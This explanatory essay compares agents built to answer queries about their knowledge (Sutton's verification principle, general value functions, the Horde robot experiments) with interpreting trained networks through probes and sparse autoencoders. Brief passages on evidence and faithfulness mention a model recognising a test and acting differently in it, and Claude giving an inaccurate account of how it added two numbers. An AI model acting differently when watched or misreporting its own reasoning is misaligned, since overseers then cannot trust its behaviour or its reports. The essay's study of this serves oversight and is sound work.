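# Building agents whose knowledge can be queried, or interpreting opaque agents after training

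## What an agent knows, and two ways of finding out

An artificial agent, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that edits code or books travel, repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. Agents learn about their surroundings, and the people who build or supervise them often need to know what they have learned. One way to find out is to build the agent so that its knowledge consists of explicit predictions, which a person can ask for and check. Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, has long argued for such agents. The other way is to train the agent for performance and then study the finished network to work out what its internal computations represent. Researchers call this study mechanistic interpretability.

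### One question, three places to look

Zakershahrak (2025) points out in *Interpretable by Design* that a typical warehouse robot has no way to answer the question "Can you reach the loading dock from here?" Its network has learned something about which places connect to which, but it outputs only the next movement. To get an answer, the owner has to send the robot to try or run a planning program that takes a lot of computation.

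Zakershahrak's remedy is an output built for the purpose. The network takes in the robot's situation together with a coded query, and it passes each type of query to its own output module. For the dock question the module produces a map of the places that the robot can reach within *H* steps. The design covers four families of query:

- point queries, which return a value or an action for one situation;
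- set queries, such as everywhere within reach;
- path queries, such as the shortest route to the dock;
- comparative queries, such as which of two goals is better.

During training a program works out the correct answers from the known rules of the environment, and the network learns to match them.

A researcher could also examine the robot's activations, the numbers that the units of its network produce while it processes an input. They could record the activations at many positions in the warehouse, note whether a route to the dock exists from each position, and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict this from the activations. Or they could use a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and look for a feature that corresponds to the dock. Both methods can be tried even if nobody had the dock in mind when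 training the robot.

Another way to find out what an agent knows is to watch what it does. If the owner orders the robot to the dock and it arrives, that settles whether it had the information it needed. If it doesn't arrive, it may lack the information, but the route may also be blocked, or the robot may have put another goal first. A well-chosen task leaves fewer possible explanations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained a model on a secret word and then asked it to hint at any word it liked. A model that had learned the secret should keep hinting at that word. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give reasons to be cautious about behavioural evidence. Two networks can produce the same outputs by very different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails in new conditions, and a model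 may recognise a test and act differently in it.

Watching the robot also answers a slightly different question from the owner's. "Can you reach the dock?" is about whether any course of action leads there, but the robot's behaviour shows only where the course it takes leads.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. The reward is a single number, and the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards over time. One observation rarely reveals enough about the environment, so the agent keeps a state, a running summary of its past experience. The agent's policy is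 the rule it uses to choose an action given its state.

The return is the total reward still to come. Most formulations give later rewards less weight by means of a discount, γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

If the robot earns 10 for arriving at the dock and nothing otherwise, then with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 when it arrives on the third step and about 5.9 when it arrives on the sixth.

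A value function estimates the return to expect from a state, or from an action in that state, if the agent keeps to a given policy π:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

A person could already ask for this knowledge, but it is narrow. A value of 8.1 could mean a dock three steps away or a battery charger that gives a reward of 8.1 on the next step. A different signal gives a more useful answer. If the signal is 1 when the robot arrives at the dock and 0 otherwise, and we stop counting at arrival and remove the discount, the expected total is the probability that the robot reaches the dock under that policy. A general value function extends a value function in this way, so that it predicts the future total of any chosen signal.

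The agent that Sutton and colleagues describe also has a transition model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. The agent plans by using this model to predict the results of actions before taking them. A transition model is an explicit form of world model, the part of an agent that predicts what follows from its actions. Other agents may have only an implicit world model, within a network that nobody designed to contain one.

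### How developers make a language-model agent

Sutton and colleagues want their agent to learn from ordinary experience, with every moment treated alike, and they give low priority to special training sets and human assistance. Developers of language-model agents instead start with a special training set, an enormous body of text on which they pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). According to the survey *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), they usually then fine-tune the network on example instructions and responses before applying reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

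To turn this into an agent, developers put the model in a loop. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the language model as a policy that learns within a sequence of decisions. The terms above carry over fairly easily. The text so far is the state, the next token or a whole command is the action, and the network's probabilities over possible continuations are the policy. The commands go to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches to tool use: describing the tools in the prompt, training the model on examples of their use, and rewarding it for using them well. Many developers combine them. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that starts with examples and then rewards outcomes,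 so the model learns by trial and error when to call a tool and which one to call.

No stage of this process creates a separate output for questions about loading docks. The model can still seem queryable, because anyone can type such a question and get a reply in fluent English, but that reply comes from the same policy as everything else the model writes. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, observe that preference training rewards answers people accept and does not directly supervise the model's internal states. A reply may therefore not match the computation behind it.

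### Information present, used and reported

We need separate evidence that a network contains a fact, that it acts on the fact, and that it will report the fact, because one does not imply the next.

Information is present in a network if an observer can recover it from the activations. Villuri and colleagues say a model knows something to the degree that a simple linear classifier can predict it from the activations, and expresses it to the degree that someone can predict it from the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures both by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier applied to its internals, and the two results are directly comparable because the measure is the same.

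An agent's activations can contain information that the agent doesn't use. A robot's activations might encode the colour of the dock door because the camera recorded it, even if no part of the route depends on the colour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined this issue in language networks, and Barez and colleagues now treat it as a basic rule of the field that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether later computation uses it. They add that a sufficiently complex probe may compute the answer itself from other information.

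To show that an agent uses a piece of information, a researcher has to interfere with that information. One way is to remove the component of the activations that the probe reads and see whether the robot's route changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, though a clumsy removal may also have damaged something else. If the route stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information. Another way is to replace the information with something different. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a replacement in the company's model, Claude. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal features for Texas partway through the computation. When they replaced these with features for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento, which showed that the model was using the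 intermediate step.

A model can also give the right answer but wrongly report how it got there. The same Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

Villuri and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they gave a small language model 1,200 logical conclusions to verify. Half were invalid, but the model answered YES to every one. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model's output also carried this information. Its scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions well (0.89), but put them all on the YES side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe.

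An agent is queryable on a question if it has an output that reports an answer on request, in a form that can be checked against later events or a known truth. It is opaque on a question if it contains the information, and perhaps uses it, but no output reliably reports it. Both terms are relative to the question, so a robot could be queryable about the dock and opaque about why it avoids aisle four.

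A report is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the agent's decision. The usual source for this definition is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. The paper treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will deviate from it somewhere. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more behavioural test, which an explanation passes if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is easier to measure and often what a user wants. But an explanation could pass by matching the model's behaviour while misdescribing how it computes, so the stricter definition is safer when the cause of a decision matters.

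Faithfulness is also separate from truth. In Zakershahrak's network, the module that answers the dock question and the module that picks movements share their earlier layers, but neither receives the other's output. The first could correctly report that the dock is within reach while the second picks movements for other reasons. Designing an agent to be queryable therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone has tested it by the same standards as any explanation produced after training.

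### Calibration and the Brier score

It is easier to judge whether a report is true of the world, provided the agent states a probability and we can then observe the outcome. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if the robot is well calibrated, it succeeds about 70% of the times it puts its chance of success at 70%.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rates a set of forecasts with one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

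$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose the robot forecasts whether it will reach four places within a minute, and then tries each.

| Destination | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading dock | 0.9 | reached (1) | 0.01 |
| Charging point | 0.8 | reached (1) | 0.04 |
| Aisle four | 0.6 | not reached (0) | 0.36 |
| Fire exit | 0.3 | not reached (0) | 0.09 |

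The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the Brier score is 0.50 / 4 = 0.125. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Most of the penalty comes from aisle four, where the robot gave the wrong answer the higher probability.

A robot that stated 0.5 every time would score 0.25 here. It would also be perfectly calibrated on these four trips, since it reached half the places, though four forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. Its forecasts would be useless to anyone choosing between the trips. Unlike calibration alone, the Brier score rewards telling the cases apart. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging.

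A network's confidence can sometimes be corrected after training if it is too high or too low. Zakershahrak divides each module's raw scores by a constant, which he fits on data held back from training, and lets the network decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. In his test environments every move has a fixed result, so the dock either is within reach or isn't, and a confidence of 0.9 describes only how far to trust the network.

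None of this favours either strategy by itself, because a probe can also output probabilities, and the same formula can score them. The formula does require an outcome, though. If the robot reports that it can't reach the dock and therefore never tries, its behaviour won't show whether the report was right.

### What decides between the strategies

Interpretability is closer to frontier systems, the most capable general models of the day, because its researchers already work on language models, though they have to keep up as the networks grow. Zakershahrak's built-in answers come from grid worlds of at most 32 by 32 cells, where a program can compute the truth. The Alberta Plan is a research programme for an agent, and its proposers were still working out the agent's parts in 2022. For frontier systems to have built-in answers, either agents designed to provide them must become far more capable,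 or developers must find a way to give language models the same kind of outputs.

Building an agent that can answer queries about its knowledge requires extra outputs and extra training data, and learning to produce those answers may reduce the reward the agent earns. Interpreting an agent after training can leave its performance unchanged, but it takes more work from researchers. In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits behind a single prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

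An overseer, someone who has to check, correct or stop the agent, may need to know why it acts as it does, and the answers may not explain that. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case. The robot's owner could face a milder version of the same problem. A well-calibrated forecast that the dock is within reach helps a dispatcher plan the day's deliveries, but it is of little help to a supervisor who wants to know why the robot keeps going somewhere else.

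## Sutton's principle that knowledge must be verifiable by its holder

A forecast that the loading dock is within reach can become wrong when a shelf moves or a door jams, and somebody then has to notice and revise it. In a group of short essays from November 2001, Sutton argued that the machine should do this itself. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) states this as the verification principle, that a system can acquire knowledge and keep it correct "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". An essay dated the previous day explains what such checking would involve (Sutton, 2001).

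His argument has four steps:

1. People cannot maintain very large bodies of knowledge.
2. Knowledge that nobody maintains goes wrong.
3. A system with a lot of knowledge must therefore check it for itself.
4. It can check only what it can compare with its own experience.

### Knowledge that outgrows its maintainers

Many early chess programs contained hand-written rules for what kind of move to make in different kinds of position. There were too many kinds of position, and the rules interacted in ways that programmers hadn't foreseen. The programs needed constant repair, and programs that searched possible moves soon overtook them. Sutton sums up the lesson as "Never program anything bigger than your head".

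His larger target is CYC, Doug Lenat's database of common-sense facts. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a master's thesis that Sutton supervised, reports that people had spent more than 900 person-years entering those facts. Errors came from typing slips, wrong classifications and unstated context. For example, if Dracula is a vampire and vampires don't exist, somebody has to add that Dracula does exist inside a novel. A new fact can also conflict with any old one. A thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs to compare, and a million make about 500 billion, not counting what follows from those facts. Koop says CYC had long been too large to check exhaustively.

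CYC is good evidence that maintaining a knowledge base by hand is expensive and gets harder as it grows, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on size. A team can maintain more than any one member understands, and software can catch some contradictions. People also don't have to enter every fact by hand, because a language model takes facts from text. However, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the language-model framework has no definition of actual knowledge.

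For the second step, *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (Sutton, 2001) assumes that any large store of knowledge will contain some errors from the start. Other errors arise because the world changes or was never fully known. For example, Sutton may not know whether Leslie will be there if he takes a bagel to her office, or how long the drive to work will take. But knowledge goes out of date at very different rates. Among Sutton's examples of database facts, "you have a meeting scheduled with John at 3:30" expires the same day, while "a canary is a kind of bird" may never need revision. The step is most convincing for the kind of knowledge a robot uses to get around.

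### What Deep Blue could check

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scored each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow, so no one had to tell it which moves were good. Sutton counts this as verification, because the search tree supports the machine's belief that a move is good.

Deep Blue couldn't search to the end of the game, however. Where its search stopped, it scored the position with a function that people had tuned, and it had no way to assess that function. If the function had overrated bishops, the search would have favoured moves that kept them. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own scoring function by temporal-difference learning. After each move it shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted its last estimate towards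 the actual result.

Both programs also took as given what each move does. The rules of a board game specify this, but there are no such rules for predicting whether Leslie will be in her office. Sutton complains that planning systems almost always relied on people to enter the effects of actions, even when those effects made up most of what the system knew.

Even if people can't check everything an agent knows, the agent doesn't have to check its own knowledge, because a separate program could do it or people could check a sample. Sutton prefers self-assessment on practical grounds, because a system that can tell when it is wrong may be able to correct itself. A separate checker would also find errors, but someone would have to maintain it.

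The principle as Sutton first stated it doesn't require experience, since Deep Blue verified its moves by calculation, without trying them on an opponent. His recent statements are just as broad. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he accepts a formally valid proof or a program that runs successfully as ways for a system to evaluate its own work.

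### Doorways, chairs and the test of experience

The fourth step comes from Sutton's work on agents that act in the world. Sutton says that if a robot's vision system labeled something a doorway and the robot couldn't get through it, the robots of the time would learn nothing from the failure. Their knowledge was grounded, meaning tied to sensation and action, but they had no test that would count the failed passage as evidence against the label, so a person had to correct it.

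Sutton describes a chair in the same way. A detector that responds to how chairs look depends on people to say which objects are chairs. If the robot has routines for trying to sit and can measure whether it succeeded, it can improve its detector without people's help. This changes the concept, because the detector would now include a sturdy crate but not a museum chair behind a rope. Sutton acknowledges the change by calling the result a "sittable thing" recognizer.

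Verifying a claim also takes much more work than stating it. The sentence "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is short, but to test it, the robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and getting past people, plus a separate test for whether it has arrived. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives an extreme case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

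An earlier essay, Sutton (2000), gives the general form of a testable claim. A prediction depends on the state in which the agent makes it, a policy for behaving, and an event that ends the test. The agent follows the policy until the event occurs, then compares the prediction with what happened, without needing a person to interpret the result.

Sutton gives the example of knowing that if you go to the street corner at noon, a bus will come within the hour. An agent could represent this with a test that ends when the bus arrives and a prediction that the clock will then read one o'clock or earlier. This would be better than assigning a one-in-six chance of a bus to each ten-minute slot. If the agent treats those slots as independent, it leaves a chance of (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, that no bus comes within the hour.

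Sutton also makes a stronger claim in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, an undated set of slides. He argues that an agent gains information about the world only through its sensors and affects it only through its actions, so everything it knows about the world is a fact about its experience. This conclusion goes too far. An astronomer learns about a star only through instruments, but the claim that the star is hot is about the star, not the instruments. The fourth step requires only the weaker claim that an agent's evidence about the world must reach it through experience.

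### Four hard cases

Mathematics satisfies the verification principle but not the fourth step. In his slides, Sutton sets mathematics aside on the grounds that it is true in any world and so isn't knowledge about this one. An agent can still verify that there are infinitely many prime numbers by checking a proof, just as Deep Blue verified a move. The agent could also predict that a proof-checking program will accept the proof, but that prediction is about the program, and a faulty program could accept a supposed proof of a false theorem.

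Past events are harder to verify. If a forklift hit a rack last Tuesday, an agent can predict that the rack will have a dent and that the camera recording will show the collision. Once someone repairs the rack and deletes the recording, there may be nothing left to check, although the collision still happened. The slides require an agent's state to be useful for predicting and controlling future experience. An agent built strictly to this requirement could forget the collision once it no longer made a difference to the future, even though an accident investigator might later want that memory.

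Sutton's example of a static database fact is "Springfield is the capital of Illinois." It can be turned into the prediction that if I look up Illinois in an atlas, I will read that its capital is Springfield. But Springfield is the capital because of a legal decision, and the prediction is partly about the atlas. If the atlas lists Chicago, the agent can't tell from the failed prediction alone whether its fact or its atlas is wrong. In the slides, Sutton puts "Joe Biden is president of the US" in the same group and concedes that there is "quite a gap" between such facts and predictions of experience.

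Koop worked through a simpler example in detail, in which knowing that a ball is behind a screen means predicting that a search would end with the sight of the ball. In her small simulation, one of four actions usually returned a 1, which stood for seeing the ball, and the others usually returned 0. The search picked actions at random until it found a 1 or had tried every action a set number of times. The agent's prediction that a search would succeed started at 0.50, rose to 0.88 on the next step and stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 for the rest of a 20-step sample, although most of its actions during those steps returned 0. The agent had learned that something was there even when it wasn't sensing it. Looking up a capital is also a search, but it is much harder to specify in terms of sensations and actions.

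Claims about other minds lose the most when they are restated as predictions. "Leslie is annoyed about the meeting" could become a set of predictions about curt replies and declined invitations, but Leslie might be annoyed and too polite to show it, or might show all of these signs just from being busy. Sutton accepts much of this loss in his April 2001 essay "Subjective Knowledge". He treats the physical world as a hypothesis that explains an individual's experience, holds that our sense of other people also arises from experience, and argues that there is no satisfactory way to compare two people's experiences directly.

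Critics raised the same difficulties, about the past and other minds, against the logical positivists, a philosophical movement of the 1920s and 1930s that tied the meaning of a factual statement to how someone could verify it. Sutton's April essay ends with a note to himself to relate his view to theirs. Sutton's verification principle is more modest than the positivists' view because it is about what knowledge a system can maintain. A claim about last Tuesday can be meaningful and true even if the agent has no way to correct it. Sutton comes closer to the positivists when he says that a test for a statement also specifies what it really means.

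### When an accurate prediction counts as knowledge

On the traditional account in philosophy, knowledge requires a justified true belief, so an agent's prediction can come true without being knowledge. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) leave belief aside and ask how a general value function could meet the conditions of truth and justification.

Kearney and Pilarski treat a prediction as true to the extent that it matches the total the agent goes on to observe. Justification is meant to separate a well-founded answer from a lucky one, and the natural test is a good track record. A single success isn't enough, because a random guess is sometimes right, but with a longer record someone has to decide which situations to include. Kearney and Pilarski draw on a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a driver correctly identifies a real barn in a district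 full of barn facades. The driver is reliable across the country but unreliable in this district, and no fact about the world determines which area is the right one to judge by. A robot's forecasts about the dock could likewise be good over the whole year but poor on night shifts.

They also compared two predictions about a robotic arm while a person used it to handle objects. Both predicted the discounted future total of the elbow motor's angle over roughly 2.5 seconds, and both used the same learning method. They differed only in the features that described the arm's situation. One prediction rose and fell before the angle did. The other just followed the current angle, yet it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. An agent that judged its knowledge by this error alone would keep the second prediction, even though it gave no warning of changes in the angle.

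One example with two predictions is enough to show that average error can favour the wrong one. It is weaker evidence against checking predictions by experience, because an agent could also use the record to test whether a prediction moves before or after the signal. But someone would have to decide that advance warning matters, and Kearney and Pilarski point out that engineers still chose by hand what such systems predicted and how they used the predictions. Kearney and Pilarski suggest that an agent might use internal signals about its own learning to help judge whether a prediction is justified.

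### Why predictions alone don't supply objects

An agent with many justified predictions may still lack an ontology, a set of categories for the things in its world. Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue this in *Making Meaning*, using three categories from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that they call sensation, perception and generality. For a camper, smelling smoke is sensation, and connecting it with fire is perception. To decide that the smoke comes from a campfire and not a forest fire, the camper needs generality, which means applying a general concept to a particular case.

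A general value function has the first two. Its raw observations are sensation, and its estimate relates them to a future signal, which is perception. But the estimate blends everything the agent has experienced in a given state. An agent may accurately predict how soon it will bump into a wall and still be unable to tell that this is the same wall it bumped into 10 and 100 steps ago. Koop's agent has a similar gap, because its search would still succeed if someone replaced the hidden ball with an identical one.

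Kearney and Oxton suggest building models out of many predictions, so that the agent can compare one situation with another. They think the problem lies in how designers connect predictions, and that better learning methods alone won't solve it. Sutton could reply that his agents were always meant to have more than isolated predictions. The Alberta Plan includes a transition model, and its state could in principle record which wall is which. But the agent would have to construct that state from its own experience, and Koop's four-action simulation is far from doing that. The slides leave open whether models of this kind can connect experience to abstract knowledge.

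### Who does the verifying

Sutton wants the agent itself to be able to verify its knowledge. He wants it to maintain its own representations, "perhaps different from those of others", and contrasts this with databases like CYC, whose designers work hard to make the contents easy for people to read. In his slides, he describes experience as private and impossible for others to verify, but grants that public terms are better for everything people do, except perhaps creating AI.

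An agent could therefore satisfy the verification principle and still be opaque to its owner. It might keep thousands of accurate predictions about combinations of sensor readings that nobody has named, yet have no output that answers a question about the dock. If its categories don't match ours, it may have no prediction that corresponds to "the dock".

For a machine, though, experience doesn't have to be as private as Sutton suggests. Engineers can record a robot's sensor readings and its predictions, and an overseer can compare them just as the robot does. But the overseer might find that the robot's forecasts of a signal were well calibrated and still not know what the signal stood for.

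## General value functions: how a prediction is posed, learned and checked

With a general value function (GVF), the designer settles what a forecast is about before the agent learns anything. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, defined a GVF by four choices:

- a policy π, the way of behaving that the question is about;
- a cumulant *c*, the signal to add up;
- a continuation function γ, the probability in each state that the counting goes on;
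- a terminal value *z*, an amount to add when the counting stops.

If the counting stops at step *T*, the total is

$$G_t = C_{t+1} + C_{t+2} + \dots + C_T + z(S_T)$$

and the GVF is the average of this total when the agent starts in state *s* and follows π:

$$v(s;\pi,\gamma,c,z) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ \text{actions} \sim \pi,\ T \sim \gamma\,]$$

This is the exact answer to the question, and usually nobody knows it. The agent learns an approximation to it.

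An ordinary discount is the special case in which γ is the same in every state. If γ is 0.9, the counting has a 10% chance of stopping on each step, so on average later signals count for less, exactly as they do with a discount of 0.9. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, points out that a constant γ gives an average span of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.95, the chance of stopping on each step is 1 in 20, so the average span is 20 steps, just as a fair die takes six throws on average to show a three.

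When a general value function's question ends, the signal it predicts stops being added up, but the agent carries on. White gives the example of a car whose journey ends at its destination. A question about its fuel use could end at the halfway mark, or when it starts to rain.

### Energy to reach the dock

Suppose the warehouse robot has to predict how much energy it will use driving to its dock. The policy is to drive to the dock, and the cumulant is the energy spent on each step. γ is 1 until the robot docks and 0 when it does, and the terminal value is 0. After each step, temporal-difference learning moves the prediction *V* part of the way towards a target:

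$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} V(S_{t+1}) + (1-\gamma_{t+1})\,z_{t+1} - V(S_t)\,]$$

The step size α sets how far the prediction moves toward the target. Suppose the robot predicts it will use 10 units, uses 3 on the next step, and then predicts it will use 8 for the rest of the trip. The target is 3 + 8 = 11. The original prediction was 1 too low, so a step size of 0.1 raises it to 10.1.

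The 8 is itself a guess that may be wrong. But on the last step before the dock, γ is 0, so the target is just the energy spent on that step. That prediction improves first, and over repeated trips the improvement spreads back to earlier points on the route.

The robot can make each update immediately, without waiting for the trip to end. White shows that a long prediction also needs the same memory and computation per step as a short one. A method that compared each prediction with the finished total would have to store every situation along the way.

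A robot with dozens of sensors rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it describes each situation by a list of features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of those features. An update changes the weights of the active features, which also changes the prediction in every other situation that shares them.

To check the prediction, an overseer can add up the energy the robot uses on a trip and compare the total with the robot's initial prediction. One trip is weak evidence, though, because a GVF predicts an average. If the trip uses 6 units when the aisles are clear and 16 when they are busy, and both are equally common, then the correct prediction is 11, even though no trip uses 11 units. A dispatcher worried about a flat battery should instead ask how likely the trip is to drain it.

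### Three more questions in the same form

| Question | Policy | Cumulant | Counting stops when | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps will the robot take to stop if it brakes now? | always brake | 1 on every step | the wheels are nearly still | 0 |
| Will the battery run out on the way to the dock? | drive to the dock | 0 | the robot docks or the battery is flat | 1 if flat, 0 if docked |
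| If the robot follows this wall to its end, will it be near an obstacle? | follow the wall | 0 | the wall ends | the robot's current prediction of a bump |

The answer to the battery question is a probability, so the Brier score applies directly. The wall question, from Sutton and colleagues, uses one GVF inside another. The inner GVF predicts the chance of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds of random movement, and that chance defines "near an obstacle". Any error in the inner prediction carries over to the outer one.

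The agent can also learn the policy instead of following one fixed in advance. It does this by always choosing the action with the highest prediction. If the cumulant is the reading of a light sensor, the agent learns how to find light as well as how much to expect.

### Learning about behaviour the agent isn't following

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its owner may want to know what would happen under many. Trying a thousand policies for five seconds each takes 83 minutes and gives one result per policy, from one starting point. With off-policy learning, the robot can learn about a policy whenever its own behaviour matches it.

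*Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time by Temporal-Difference Learning* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of predicting how long a car takes to stop. Drivers often brake briefly without stopping. A temporal-difference update needs only one step of experience, so a system could learn every time the driver brakes, not just from complete stops.

The learning algorithm weights each step by a ratio, ρ, which is the probability of the action under the policy the prediction is about divided by its probability under the actual behaviour. If the prediction is about constant braking and the driver brakes one time in five in that situation, a braking step gets a weight of 5 and any other step gets a weight of 0.

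Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable when the agent learns off-policy and its predictions share features. Suppose a robot predicts how many times it will bump into something if it drives down a corridor and across a junction. It never bumps into anything, so the correct prediction is 0. Its predictor has a single weight *w*, and predicts *w* in the corridor and 2*w* at the junction. Let *w* start at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1.

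The robot moves from the corridor to the junction without a bump. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.8 above the corridor prediction, so *w* rises to 1.08. This also raises the junction prediction to 2.16, so the next target will be higher. If the robot then crosses the junction, where the counting stops, the target is 0 and the update cuts *w* to about 0.65. But if the robot always turns at the junction instead of crossing it, that step doesn't match the policy and gets a weight of 0. Nothing then corrects the junction prediction, and *w* grows by 8% on every visit.

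The trouble is that each update moves its own target, and ordinary temporal-difference learning ignores this. Gradient temporal-difference methods allow for it. They keep a second set of weights, *h*, which learns what error to expect from the current features *x*, and they use it to correct the main update. In the simplest version, with δ for the temporal-difference error and *x*′ for the next features, the update is

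$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\rho\,[\,\delta x - \gamma\,(h^\top x)\,x'\,]$$

Once *h* predicts the error of 0.8 in the corridor, the correction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. This exceeds the error, so *w* falls from 1 to 0.936.

White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) state in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that the gradient method GTD(λ) is guaranteed to converge in this setting, and that its computation per step still grows only in proportion to the number of features. Even so, their own earlier runs diverged when they used a larger step size for the main weights or a smaller one for the second set. The guarantee also doesn't remove the noise that large values of ρ introduce, a problem White's thesis leaves for future work.

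### Robot experiments, from eight policies to a thousand

Sutton and colleagues tested these ideas on the Critterbot, a mobile robot that they could safely drive into walls for hours. Their software, Horde, consists of many small learners called demons. Each demon learns one GVF from a shared stream of experience.

One demon predicted how many time steps, each about 30 milliseconds, the robot would need to stop spinning. It learned to do this on carpet, then adapted when the experimenters held the robot in the air, and again when they put it on a wooden floor. Sutton's verification principle calls for this kind of maintenance, since the demon adapted without anyone signalling the change.

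In another test, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, while eight demons each learned how to maximize a different sensor reading. When each demon was then given control of the robot, 30 times per evaluation, all eight did nearly as well as possible. Learning one such policy by following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning eight in a row would have taken 200,000, twice as long as learning them together. The saving would be much greater with more demons. Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of demons at once, but they report this only as a demonstration of speed. Their results on what demons learned come from running one to eight at a time.

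Modayil and colleagues then measured accuracy on a large scale. Their robot followed the walls of a small pen for 3 hours and 20 minutes and learned 2,160 predictions, updating them all ten times a second. Of these, 212 were about its 53 sensor readings and internal variables, each over four time spans from 0.1 to 8 seconds. The rest were about 487 of its features over the same spans. Every prediction used the same 6,065 features, of which 457 were active at any moment, and the same step size, 0.1/457. A laptop completed each round of updates in 55 of the 100 milliseconds available.

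Modayil and colleagues scored each prediction by dividing its mean squared error by the variance of the actual totals. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. All 2,160 predictions finished below 1, and most of the improvement came in the first half hour. Beating a constant is a modest standard, but they also examined a forecast of a light sensor's readings over 8 seconds. The forecast rose before the robot reached the lamp, and its error nearly matched that of the best fixed weights they could calculate afterwards.

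The same method was also applied to a robotic arm for training new amputees. The user had to switch between joints in a fixed order. Within 15 minutes, four GVFs learned to anticipate which joint the user would move next. Modayil and colleagues calculated that offering the joints in the predicted order would reduce the switching time in the recorded session to 8.49 minutes, compared with 9.98 minutes for the best fixed order. They did not report a trial in which users worked with the predicted order.

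All 2,160 predictions were about a single policy, wall-following. White and colleagues extended the work to predictions about other policies. Their robot moved mostly at random while 795 GVFs predicted its 53 sensor readings over three time spans under five policies, such as always driving forward or always turning clockwise. Every five seconds on average, the robot interrupted its random movement to test the predictions. It followed one of the five policies for five seconds and compared the outcome with what it had predicted. Over 7.3 hours, the average score fell below 1 and no prediction diverged.

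Those tests took up half the robot's time, which would make it impossible to check many more policies. White and colleagues therefore replaced them with an estimate of the mean squared projected Bellman error, which the robot could calculate while learning. This error measures how far each prediction is from the next signal plus the next prediction, leaving out any part of the gap that the features can't express. On 265 questions that were also tested directly, both the estimate and the error found by the tests fell as the robot learned and rose when the experimenters wiped its weights. They then gave the robot 1,000 questions about 1,000 randomly generated policies, and the estimated error over seven hours showed that it was learning.

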